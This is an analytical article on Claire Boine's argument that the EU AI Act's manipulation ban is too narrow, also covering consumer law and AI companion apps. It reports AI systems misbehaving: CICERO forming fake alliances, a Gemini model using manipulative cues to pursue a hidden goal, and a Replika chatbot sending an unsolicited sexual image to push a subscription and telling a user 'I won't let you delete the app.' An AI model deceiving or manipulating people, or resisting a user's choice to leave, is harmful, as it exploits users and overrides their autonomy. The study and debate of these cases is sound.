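# Claire Boine on AI manipulation and EU law

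## What does Boine mean by manipulation, and what does AI change?

Claire Boine is a legal scholar who studies how European Union law deals with artificial intelligence. Boine earned a law degree at Nantes and a master's in public policy at Harvard, and worked on gun violence prevention at Boston University before starting a doctorate in AI law, according to the University of Ottawa profile page *Claire Boine*. The Future of Life Institute's June 2026 podcast episode *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design (with Claire Boine)* lists Boine as assistant professor in technology, law and AI governance at the European University Institute.

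In *The AI Act Manipulation Gap* (2025), an article in the Emory International Law Review, Boine argues that the EU's new AI law leaves out much of the manipulation that AI systems make possible. A version with later additions is the third chapter of Boine's Ottawa dissertation, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025). The dissertation traces gaps in EU law to beliefs that lawmakers never examined. For manipulation, the belief is that people decide rationally and freely unless something subverts their reason. The other two studies deal with general-purpose AI and with AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant. The companion study updates one that Boine published in 2023.

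Four EU laws recur in the argument:

- The AI Act, the 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets safety requirements for high-risk systems and, in Article 5, bans a short list of practices, some kinds of manipulation among them.
- The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) forbids unfair selling to consumers, and usually judges a practice by its effect on the "average consumer", a reasonably informed and attentive buyer.
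- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the conditions on which organisations may collect and use personal data.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and other intermediaries, and forbids platforms to deceive or manipulate users through the design of their interfaces.

### The working idea

Boine starts from an account of online manipulation by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. In their account, someone can interfere with a person's decision by changing the person's options or how the person understands them. Boine condenses their account into "knowingly preventing someone from making an informed decision for themselves". A lie counts as manipulation if it concerns something relevant to the decision.

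Boine also treats manipulation as a problem only when it goes against the interest of the person being manipulated. This condition comes from an objection raised by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People sometimes don't know what is good for them, as with a child whose parents trick it into going to bed early, so the usual complaint against manipulation, that people know best, doesn't always hold.

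Boine gives the everyday example of some French bakeries, mostly in metro stations and shopping centres, that spread a synthetic scent of fresh baking around the shop. Passers-by may think they are hungry when they are not. They also expect the smell to come from a pastry they can buy, but the croissant on the counter is factory-made and has no smell. Boine counts the scent as manipulation, though benign, because it changes how people understand their options. By the same test, a window sign listing prices and ingredients would be persuasion, because it leaves the customer better informed.

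Nudges are harder to classify. Richard Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of how someone presents a choice that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or much altering the costs. An example is listing three options in a certain order because people tend to pick the second. Boine describes the academic dispute over whether nudging is manipulative but doesn't take a side. The working idea of manipulation still helps to classify some cases. A school canteen that moves the water to a more visible spot hides nothing and serves the pupils' interest. If a shop arranges its options so that customers take the worst deal, it is at least acting against their interest.

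*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and treats that process as always somewhat harmful, whatever the outcome. The bedtime trick would be a small wrong by this definition, whereas by Boine's it is not a problem if the child needs the sleep.

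### Four routes, and what the user does not know

Boine describes four ways AI systems can manipulate people. One is microtargeting, which tailors messages to small groups or individuals using data about them, and can target a single phone by its advertising identifier. The data doesn't have to come from the person targeted. For example, a company that buys records from a period-tracking app can learn which patterns of behaviour go with menstruation, then recognise them in women who never installed the app.

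Dark patterns are interface designs that lead users to do things they did not intend, such as a "reject all cookies" button greyed out to look disabled. Human-like traits in a chatbot encourage trust and attachment, and make people more willing to share personal information. Synthetic content includes deepfakes, such as a recording that imitated a Slovak candidate's voice to make it seem that the candidate was discussing buying votes. It circulated 48 hours before the election, too late for the party to prove it false, though Boine acknowledges that nobody can tell how much it affected the result. The operators Boine analyses, which are companies that provide, deploy or distribute a system, can also combine these methods.

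Salespeople flattered customers and campaigns spread forgeries long before AI, so Boine has to show that AI changes manipulation in kind. Boine begins with knowledge asymmetries, which are things the operator knows and the user does not. Users may not know the operator's goals. For example, a medical system may recommend treatments made by the company that built it. Users also may not know that anyone is trying to influence them. People are on their guard when they watch a television advertisement or talk to a canvasser, but much AI-enabled manipulation happens where nobody expects a sales pitch.

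Users may also fail to notice the technique. For instance, an online shop may exploit their dislike of losing out by showing a countdown to the end of a sale that does not exist. Users also rarely know what data the operator holds. Facebook will tell users that they are seeing an advertisement because they liked a page, but not what the advertiser inferred from the like, such as their sexual orientation. Some inferences concern things that people do not know about themselves.

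Some of these asymmetries owe more to AI than others. A fake countdown takes a few lines of ordinary code, and sellers concealed their commissions long before AI. The asymmetry in data is probably the newest, since machine learning can infer intimate facts from harmless-looking data about millions of people at once. Closing these gaps would not fully protect users, however. Boine cites research in which dark patterns kept influencing users who had noticed them.

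### Manipulation that nobody ordered

Boine writes that human manipulation is always intentional. With AI systems, the intention can be missing or hard to locate. It is clear when somebody trains a system to deceive. But a system can also acquire a goal its makers never had, because the measure they trained it on only approximates what they wanted. In one harmless case, an algorithm meant to teach a robot to cook pancakes without dropping them taught it to throw them as far as possible, which kept them off the ground for longer.

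A system can also reach an innocent goal by manipulative means. Meta built CICERO to play Diplomacy, a strategy game of alliances and conquest, and tried to train it to be honest with other players. CICERO still became good at deception. It formed fake alliances to trick opponents into leaving themselves open to attack.

Social media feeds are the least clear of Boine's cases. Meta tunes an algorithm to raise advertising revenue through clicks, and the algorithm may come to promote addictive posts. Meta didn't set out to addict users, but it is aware that its platform leads to serious addiction.

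Akbulut and colleagues tested something close to this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to pursue the goal with manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to use those cues, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. They counted the cues only on questions of public policy, where 30.3% of replies contained them in the first condition and 8.8% in the second.

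So a goal alone can lead a model to manipulate people, as Boine says. But somebody had still written a covert goal into the prompt, so this tested manipulation without explicit instructions to manipulate, and a human purpose was still involved. The extra cues also added little on policy questions. Both versions of the model influenced people more than static information cards did, with no significant difference between the two.

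Boine's cases fit poorly with the working idea that manipulation means *knowingly* preventing an informed decision. By that definition, CICERO manipulated people only if it knew what it was doing. Boine calls its dishonesty calculated and deliberate, which would imply that it knew, but its behavior in a board game is weak evidence for that.

The feed example suggests a better fix for the definition. An operator that learns what its system does to people and keeps running it acts knowingly, whatever it intended at the start. That would cover Meta, but not a developer that hasn't yet noticed its system manipulating users. Boine finally proposes a short definition that omits the word, "using someone as a means against themselves".

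### Voters, one at a time

Boine takes most of the political examples from Cambridge Analytica, a British marketing firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The firm paid about 32,000 people two to five dollars each to take a 120-question personality test, and had them log in to Facebook to collect the money. This gave it access to their Facebook data and their friends' data, and it eventually held psychological information on 87 million Americans. It used machine learning to link the test answers to Facebook likes and behaviour, which let it estimate the personalities of millions of people who had never seen the test. After adding voter records and other sources, it had 253 scores for each person.

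Boine worries about the use of such scores on people who care little about an issue and might otherwise not vote. The first evidence that such people are easy to sway concerns framing. In 2008 Gallup asked Americans whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, and 40% said yes. When the question was whether the government has the right to pass laws prohibiting such marriages, 63% said it does not.

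Boine adds that framing and nudges work best on people without a firm view. Rearranging a cafeteria changes which dishes people take but not which bread, because most already know what bread they like. If a campaign can find persuadable citizens who are unlikely to vote, and bring them to the polls, the people who know least about a question may end up deciding it.

The Gallup figures support this point less than Boine needs, because the two questions are about different things. Someone who thinks the state should neither recognise nor forbid these marriages can consistently answer no to both. The 23-point gap also isn't evidence that the people who shifted with the wording were uninformed.

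Boine then describes two techniques. Timur Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability cascade" for a belief that spreads because each repetition makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. This normally takes many people, but in what Boine calls the *simulated availability cascade*, a single firm creates the same impression for one person. The firm follows the person across apps and websites and controls the number and order of messages on a theme, so that they seem to come from many sources. Someone who keeps seeing stories about crime in the neighbourhood may conclude that crime there is a serious problem, even if it is not. Boine argues that in a country with free media, nobody could previously do this to a chosen individual.

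The firm's leaked documents record more than 50 million impressions on Facebook for its 2016 campaign material, 36 million on Snapchat and 25 million for display and video advertising. Boine says that the same voters saw the material on at least four apps and sites. The firm was also working at the time for the National Rifle Association and three other clients on the same side of the gun debate, and could promote similar content for all of them. This shows that the firm had the means to put similar content in front of voters repeatedly. But an impression is only a display on a screen, so the totals don't measure whether anybody came to think a topic more urgent as a result.

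In the *Babel technique*, which Boine names after the biblical tower whose builders lost their common language, a campaign sends different groups messages with conflicting values and frames, so that the public never sees everything the campaign has said. A candidate might appear as a champion of women's rights to some voters and use very conservative language about women with others, so the two groups argue from different impressions of the candidate. Boine calls this manipulative because it deliberately conceals part of the information from everyone.

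The example is weaker than the idea, because the Babel technique requires a contradictory message to another audience and Boine does not produce one. "Can't Run Her House", an advertisement against Hillary Clinton, ran in Florida in the last weeks of the 2016 campaign. Cambridge Analytica reported that it had raised Clinton's unfavourable ratings by nearly 16 points in some groups, and picked the channels that would best reach persuadable women. Boine thinks many other women would have found the advertisement sexist. It was carefully targeted but hardly secret, since it went out on cable and broadcast television and the Washington Post had the video on its website by 28 October.

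### How well does it work?

Boine writes that microtargeting "seems to have a decisive impact on elections throughout the world". In the case of Cambridge Analytica, much of the support for this claim comes from the firm's own accounts of its work, which it was selling as a service. The UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, was more skeptical after a three-year investigation. The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) quotes her describing the firm's methods as "in the main, well recognised processes using commonly available technology". The firm bought large amounts of commercial data to supplement the Facebook data and had no significant part in the Brexit referendum, according to Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica 'not involved' in EU referendum, finds ICO*.

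This does not clear the firm. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had followed the inquiry objected that Denham's letter was limited in scope and omitted later revelations, such as a report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African-American voters from voting. Denham's remark undercuts the firm's claim to a special technology, but ordinary methods can also work, so the remark doesn't establish how many votes the firm moved.

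Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much personal data add to AI persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 people in the UK discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models and give their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after. They tailored the conversations in several ways, from telling the model what the person already thought to training it on data about age, gender and party. Tailoring increased the change in opinion by 0.43 of a percentage point on average, and never by more than one point. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

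*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a later study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), is consistent with this. AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

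On balance, these results suggest that what the operator knows about a person, the asymmetry in Boine's account that looked newest, matters rather little in a political conversation. The number of claims the AI makes, more than anyone can check while chatting, seems to matter more. Where the claims are false, this fits the working idea of manipulation well enough, even without personal data. However, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), which favours Boine's account.

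The simulated availability cascade depends on repetition, which also has some support. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Repeated exposure changed how close they felt to it, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did, though personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information. But the study used a single chatbot that gave advice rather than promoting a message. None of these experiments tested sending the same person coordinated messages from several apparent sources, or hiding one group's messages from another, so Boine's two techniques remain plausible hypotheses.

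## Why does Boine think the AI Act's ban is too narrow?

The AI Act is the only EU law devoted to AI, so Boine treats it as the natural home for a general ban on AI-enabled manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) comes closest to one. It covers companies that put an AI system on the market as well as those that use one, and it applies only when four conditions hold together:

1. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
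2. These techniques distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A system can meet the first three conditions and still be legal under the Act. Suppose an online shop's AI system shows a visitor a false countdown, and the visitor hurriedly buys a kettle they would not otherwise have bought. The countdown is deceptive and changed the visitor's decision, but buying an unwanted kettle is not significant harm.

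Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The system must again distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but there is no need to show that it impaired an informed decision. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

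### How the wording changed

A draft of the Act leaked in April 2021, a week before the European Commission published its official proposal. Lawmakers changed the text again before adopting it in 2024.

| Version | General ban | Ban on exploiting vulnerability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, 2021 | Manipulating behaviour, opinions or decisions through choice architecture or other parts of an interface | Using information or predictions about people to target their vulnerabilities or special circumstances | Any detriment to the person |
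| Official proposal, 2021 | Subliminal techniques used in order to distort behaviour | Age, or physical or mental disability | Physical or psychological harm |
| Final text, 2024 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation | Significant harm |

Choice architecture is the way someone arranges the options that other people choose from. The leaked draft would therefore have covered designs that users can see, and it would have protected opinions as well as behaviour. Boine suggests that the Commission may have narrowed the ban to keep nudging legal, since nudges work by arranging choices. Certain beliefs about free will may also have influenced its decision.

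The evidence for the second reason is a working document that accompanied the proposal. The Commission had considered banning the exploitative microtargeting of voters and consumers, but decided that the proposed DSA already dealt with it. It added that data and consumer law largely did so too, by requiring transparency and consent, "thus guaranteeing the free will and choice of people". Boine takes this phrase as a sign that the Commission thinks people are free if they are informed. One phrase is weak evidence for that, particularly as the Commission's stated reason was that other laws already dealt with the problem. The wish to avoid banning nudges would explain the change without any theory of free will.

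The final text restored some of what the official 2021 proposal had dropped. Lawmakers extended the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques, which need not be subliminal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that they also added the word "effect", so the ban can cover a system even if nobody aimed to distort behaviour. Much of Boine's criticism therefore applies more strongly to the 2021 proposal than to the law now in force.

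### Does the ban assume that people are rational?

Boine objects to defining manipulation as something that gets around a person's reason, drawing on Sunstein and the philosopher Robert Noggle. They argue that a definition covering any non-rational influence on a decision is too broad, because it includes many things people accept, such as a moving charity appeal. But most manipulation steers people while leaving them able to think, so a definition that requires bypassing reason altogether is too narrow. Boine thinks the Commission adopted too narrow a definition when it replaced choice architecture with subliminal techniques.

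Boine thinks the definition assumes the rational agent of liberal economics, who will choose well if given the facts. Real people have cognitive biases, and emotion is part of how they reason. They often decide first and find arguments afterwards. Some areas of law already account for such weaknesses in the idea of free choice. Boine's example is rape law, which in many countries now covers cases without physical force.

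By far the weakest piece of Boine's evidence is a quotation from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein, who wrote that judges are more likely to grant parole at the start of the day or after a food break. The claim comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session, then jumped back after the break.

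Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who lose more often, tended to come last before a break. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to support another explanation. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before lunch would produce part of the pattern even if hunger didn't make them harsher. The study is poor evidence that hunger changes judgments, and it certainly doesn't show an effect as large as the raw figures suggest.

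Boine doesn't need the example of the judges, because the evidence for cognitive biases is broad. The legal implications of that evidence are less clear. Lawmakers can protect informed decisions without believing that anyone is perfectly rational. When they ban misleading labels, for example, they assume that people can be misled. Boine's own working idea of manipulation is also about preventing an informed decision.

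Boine's practical objection is that this view of people leaves most adults with less protection. In the working document, the Commission wrote that non-subliminal techniques might have the same manipulative effects on certain vulnerable people, particularly children. Boine infers that the Commission thought only people with impaired cognitive capacities could be manipulated by such techniques.

That inference fits the 2021 proposal, where the general ban covered only subliminal techniques, but it fits the final Act less well. Article 5(1)(a) now protects everyone from manipulative and deceptive techniques too, and Article 5(1)(b) now covers poverty, which is not a cognitive impairment.

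Traces of the assumption remain in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines are still the best available sign of how the authorities will read the bans.

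The European Commission says Article 5(1)(b) does not mention informed decisions because vulnerable people cannot protect themselves from the behaviour it prohibits "as other adults might do". It also says authorities should normally ask how a technique would affect the average individual in the targeted group. It relies heavily on transparency and consent to separate lawful persuasion from manipulation. For example, an app that teaches a language with subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it discloses them and users freely agree.

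The Commission does not consistently treat information as a cure, and elsewhere its position is closer to Boine's. Following the Act's preamble, it accepts that people may be aware of an attempt to influence them and still be unable to resist it. It also lets authorities look at the effect on a specific person where the average is a poor guide, such as when a system tailors its manipulation to that person.

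The limits on who counts as vulnerable are a more concrete gap. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), law lecturer Tegan Cohen criticised the proposal for defining vulnerability by group, because machine learning can find weak points in how a particular individual makes decisions. The final text still defines it by group. The European Commission counts some temporary situations under Article 5(1)(b), such as unemployment or heavy debt, but excludes loneliness because anybody may experience it. Somebody who exploits a lonely person may still break Article 5(1)(a), but an authority then also has to prove that the person's decision was impaired.

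### What counts as subliminal?

The AI Act does not define "subliminal", which comes from the Latin for a threshold, and neither does the 2007 EU directive that banned subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising. When the Commission presented its proposal for the Act in 2021, it gave the example of an inaudible sound played in lorry cabs to push drivers to stay on the road longer than is safe, with AI used to find the most effective frequency.

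This is the narrow, traditional sense of "subliminal", which refers to a stimulus too brief or faint for people to notice. Boine gives two older cases. A French television channel flashed images of then-President François Mitterrand 2,949 times between September 1987 and May 1988. In 2000, the word "RATS" flashed in a campaign video for George W. Bush.

Boine's main objection is that people can perceive something clearly and still not know how it affects them. Shoppers can see the false countdown, for instance, but may not notice that it is influencing them. Psychologists have found many mental processes that people cannot consciously access, and most have nothing to do with faint sounds or flashing pictures. Boine traces the focus on the senses to a philosophical tradition, associated with Descartes, in which the mind knows itself fully and only the senses can be fooled. A simpler explanation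 is that the drafters borrowed a familiar phrase from broadcasting law, but the objection to the narrow sense holds under either explanation.

The language versions of the 2021 proposal's preamble also described the techniques differently. The English version referred to techniques "beyond their consciousness", the French to techniques acting on people's *unconscious*, and the German to techniques that people do not consciously perceive. A French reader might think of psychoanalysis and a German reader of hidden sounds. Such differences can matter in court because all language versions of an EU law carry equal weight. This one has mostly gone, because the final French text refers to techniques below the threshold of a person's consciousness.

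Boine also argues that subliminal messages don't work very well. The best-known claim that they do came from the market researcher James Vicary, who said in 1957 that hidden messages in a film had raised sales of Coca-Cola and popcorn but later admitted making up the results, according to EBSCO's *Subliminal Messaging*.

Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus tested the idea properly in 2006. During a dull computer task, they flashed the name of a drink, Lipton Ice, too briefly for participants to notice. A control group saw a meaningless string of letters instead. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. The flashed name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. In a second experiment, the researchers made some participants thirsty with a salty sweet and found the same pattern.

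So a hidden message may influence a choice between two drinks, but these experiments give no reason to think it can make someone want a drink in the first place. Boine also cites a less reassuring study, in which Simon Ruch, Marc Züst and Katharina Henke (2016) found that subliminal pairings of faces with occupations still influenced people's estimates of those individuals' incomes almost half an hour later. The older experiments also used fixed stimuli, whereas the system in the lorry example searches for whatever works best on drivers.

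Boine adds that Western fears of subliminal influence grew out of the Cold War, when stories of brainwashed soldiers spread after the Korean War and some Americans worried that broadcasters would flash the word "Stalin" at them. This history may explain why lawmakers took up the idea, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Boine mainly worries that subliminal influence, a fairly weak technique, will distract legislators from more dangerous ones. That was a fair criticism of the proposal, which banned no other manipulative techniques for most adults.

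### Reading "subliminal" more widely

Since the EU is unlikely to rewrite the Act soon, Boine also suggests ways for authorities and courts to interpret the existing text more broadly. One is to read "subliminal" as covering any technique that conceals information from the person the system is used on. That reading would include all four knowledge asymmetries (goal, attempt, technique and data).

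Boine finds some support in the Commission's 2021 working document, which warned that toys and personal assistants could appeal to people's "subliminal perception". Its footnote cited three sources. The first was a set of 161 public responses to a White House consultation, only one of which mentioned subliminal techniques. The second was an article about digital assistants that steer users towards their makers' interests, and the third concerned home devices that had recorded families without their knowledge. Boine concludes that the Commission meant any technique people are unaware of, but whoever wrote the footnote could just as well have chosen the sources carelessly. The Commission's guidance on the UCPD is better support, because it treats opaque, data-driven persuasion as potentially manipulative.

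The wide reading also has a legal problem. The final Act lists deceptive techniques next to subliminal ones. If "subliminal" covered everything concealed from the user, "deceptive" would add almost nothing, and courts are usually reluctant to treat words in a law as redundant. Nearly every commercial AI system would also meet the first condition, because users never know everything an operator knows about them. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the Article 5 bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

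Even so, the Commission's description of subliminal techniques covers more than flashing images. It includes techniques that can influence people who remain unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effects. Most of the Commission's examples are sensory, such as masked sounds and images hidden inside other images, but they also include drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another, and altering users' sense of time so that they become impatient or dependent. The description covers Boine's asymmetries about the attempt and the technique. However, a technique doesn't count as subliminal merely because the operator hides its goal or holds data that the user doesn't know about.

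The wide reading matters less now than it would have in 2021, because an authority can often call the same conduct manipulative or deceptive. But the new terms also need definitions. In *Regulating AI*, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann argue that Article 5 uses ambiguous terms and does not specify which manipulation techniques it covers. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed definitions of subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. They also wanted the Act to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because the two influence each other.

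### Manipulating on purpose

The word "purposefully" creates a different problem, because some systems learn to manipulate people even though nobody wanted them to. Boine responds by separating purpose from intention. Product safety law is meant to prevent harm whatever the producer intended, and the AI Act is largely a product safety law.

Boine would therefore treat as purposeful anything directly attributable to how a company builds and deploys its system, including how it trains the model, designs the interface and sets up safety measures. If a company releases a system that can acquire its own goals and deceive people, the deception would count as purposeful. So would deception that arises in an ordinary conversation with a user, since the company built the system for such conversations. A hacker's interference or an unauthorised modification would not count.

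Boine borrows part of this from the French data protection authority, which recommends that developers include the riskiest foreseeable capabilities when they define a model's purpose. The authority rejects the argument that developers cannot define a purpose because the model may develop characteristics they did not anticipate.

The language versions that helped Boine with "subliminal" are a problem for her here, because the final French text uses *délibérément* ("deliberately") and the German uses *absichtlich* ("intentionally"). The word "effect" shows that a company need not intend to distort anyone's behaviour, but a court could still require it to have chosen a manipulative technique on purpose.

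The European Commission nevertheless takes a position close to Boine's. It says the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". For example, a system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they win approval from the people who rate its answers. The Commission also treats deceptive techniques as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply.

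Unlike Boine's reading, the Commission's guidelines exempt manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. If a chatbot sometimes used manipulative cues unprompted, as the one Akbulut and colleagues tested did, Boine would attribute the cues to the company that released it. Under the guidelines, the company could argue that the cues were incidental and point to its safeguards. The exemption gives companies a reason to invest in safeguards, but it leaves room for dispute about how much manipulation is incidental.

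### The harm condition

Even if courts accepted both of Boine's readings, they would still have to find significant harm. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells authorities to weigh how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small, temporary effects can count if they happen often. That could help a case against a social media feed that does a little damage to millions of people every day.

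This condition can decide whether an AI companion is banned. In one of the Commission's examples, a companion app makes users emotionally dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicide. Another example is an app that also has human-like features that keep users engaged, but it falls outside the ban because it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A company may not know which kind of app it has built until people have used it for months.

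The condition also excludes much of the political manipulation that concerns Boine. If a campaign uses AI to mislead a woman about a candidate and she stays at home on election day, her loss is not physical, psychological or financial. The Commission mentions wider harm to society mainly as something that can compound these individual harms. The campaign might therefore escape the ban however widely a court reads "subliminal" and "purposefully".

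*Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a broader idea of harm that would include the loss of people's time and of their right to an unmanipulated opinion. Lawmakers did replace "physical or psychological" harm with "significant" harm, which brought in financial losses but also set a threshold. In the final Act, this threshold probably narrows the ban more than the word "subliminal" does, although Boine's argument focuses much more on that word.

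### Changes since 2025

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices*. The penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the bans, and anyone affected can complain.

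In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built by the same company or group as their underlying general-purpose model. A manipulation case over a major developer's own chatbot would therefore usually go to the AI Office.

Lawmakers also added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate sexual images or recordings of real people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Lawmakers did not widen the bans on manipulation.

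The new bans include a rule close to Boine's reading of "purposefully". The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that a provider can break the bans without intending its system to produce such material, if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. For manipulation, a similar rule exists only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

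## What do consumer, data and platform law leave uncovered?

When the Commission narrowed its ban on manipulation in 2021, it argued that consumer, data and platform law already covered much of the problem. Boine's study of AI companions provides a way to check that claim. Starting in 2022, Boine tried Replika, made by the American company Luka, and a similar app called Anima. Boine posed as a man named John because men make up about three-quarters of such apps' users.

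John gave his Replika a female avatar and set the relationship to "friend", the only free option. The sibling, girlfriend, wife and mentor options cost money. Three minutes and 16 messages after the download, the chatbot wrote that it missed John and asked to send him a selfie. It then sent a blurred, sexually graphic picture, and the app invited him to buy a subscription to see it clearly. Boine later learned that Replika usually asks whether the user wants a "spicy" selfie or an ordinary one. Anima charged users about a dollar for some of the virtual gifts for their chatbot and rewarded users for long runs of messages.

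In three conversations, John told Replika he was thinking of deleting the app. In one, he said it was damaging his real relationships. The chatbot apologised but replied, "I won't let you delete the app." It refused again when he said he would stop eating until it let him go.

A single tester can show that an app did these things, but not how often it does them or how ordinary users react. Boine had also read other people's accounts of Replika resisting deletion, and she kept pressing the chatbot, which may have invited a dramatic answer. The selfie is better evidence because John hadn't asked for it.

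Some support comes from Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, who analysed Reddit posts about Replika and found users who put the chatbot's apparent needs before their own after it had demanded attention and expressed feelings. But people who post about their companions may not be typical users, and Boine does not weigh the harms against the benefits. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys mention reported benefits for loneliness and mental health in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*.

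### Consumer law

Boine thinks the UCPD offers the most useful tools against these apps. It forbids misleading practices, which give false information or are otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer, for instance about the results to expect from a product. It also forbids aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. Either kind of practice must be likely to make the consumer take a "transactional decision", which includes buying or keeping a product, that they would not otherwise have taken.

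Nobody has to prove significant harm, so the UCPD would cover the false countdown that sells someone an unwanted kettle.

Consumer law applies most easily to marketing. Anima's page in Google's app store advertised "a friendly AI therapist in your pocket", and Luka sold Replika as a "mental wellness app". In a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, three nonprofits collected advertisements that presented Replika as a remedy for generational trauma and a way to triple one's income. Boine argues that the same evidence would count in the EU, because the American rules on deception are similar and the American test for unfairness is harder to meet.

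During set-up, Replika warned users that it was "not equipped to give advice" and could not help in a crisis. But they saw this warning only after downloading the app, and the UCPD considers a product's overall presentation.

Luka also cited a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. Boine objects that some of these students might otherwise have gone to a counsellor, so the app may have hidden their condition from people who could treat it. That is possible, but a survey with no comparison group can't show whether Replika helped or harmed them, so it doesn't support advertising the app as a treatment.

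The selfie and the refusals might count as aggressive practices. The UCPD defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure. Boine suspects that the selfie was meant to arouse John by surprise so that he would subscribe. After three minutes, though, Luka had hardly any power over him. The refusals fit the definition better, at least for a user who has become attached to the chatbot and is trying to leave.

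In its 2021 guidance on the UCPD, the Commission wrote that using information about particular consumers' vulnerabilities for commercial purposes could amount to manipulation through undue influence. This could also apply to AI companions such as Replika, whose opening questionnaire, according to the American complaint, lets the app adapt to a user's psychological needs and weaknesses.

### Who counts as vulnerable?

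The UCPD normally judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer. If a practice is likely to affect only an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could have foreseen this, authorities consider the average member of that group instead. Boine thinks AI companions that behave as Replika did already break the law where minors are concerned. Replika's advertising also targets lonely or depressed people, whom Boine would count as vulnerable.

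The law is less clear about healthy adults who become attached to a chatbot. Boine argues that the attachment is itself a vulnerability. Luka's chief executive has compared falling in love with Replika to falling in love with a therapist, and said that nobody can prevent either. Boine replies that therapists are not supposed to encourage such feelings or send their patients sexual pictures, and that doing so would breach professional diligence, the standard of care that the UCPD requires of traders.

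The comparison works only if companion apps have to meet a therapist's standards. The UCPD measures diligence by honest practice in the trader's own field, and a company could say that its field is entertainment. A similar problem arises in medical device law, where a product's status depends largely on the use its manufacturer intends. Francesca Gennari, a researcher at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, and her co-authors suggest looking instead at how a companion actually functions. Existing law could then reach further than Boine assumes, because medical devices can also be high-risk systems under the AI Act. However, Gennari and her co-authors agree that EU and US law currently protect people too little.

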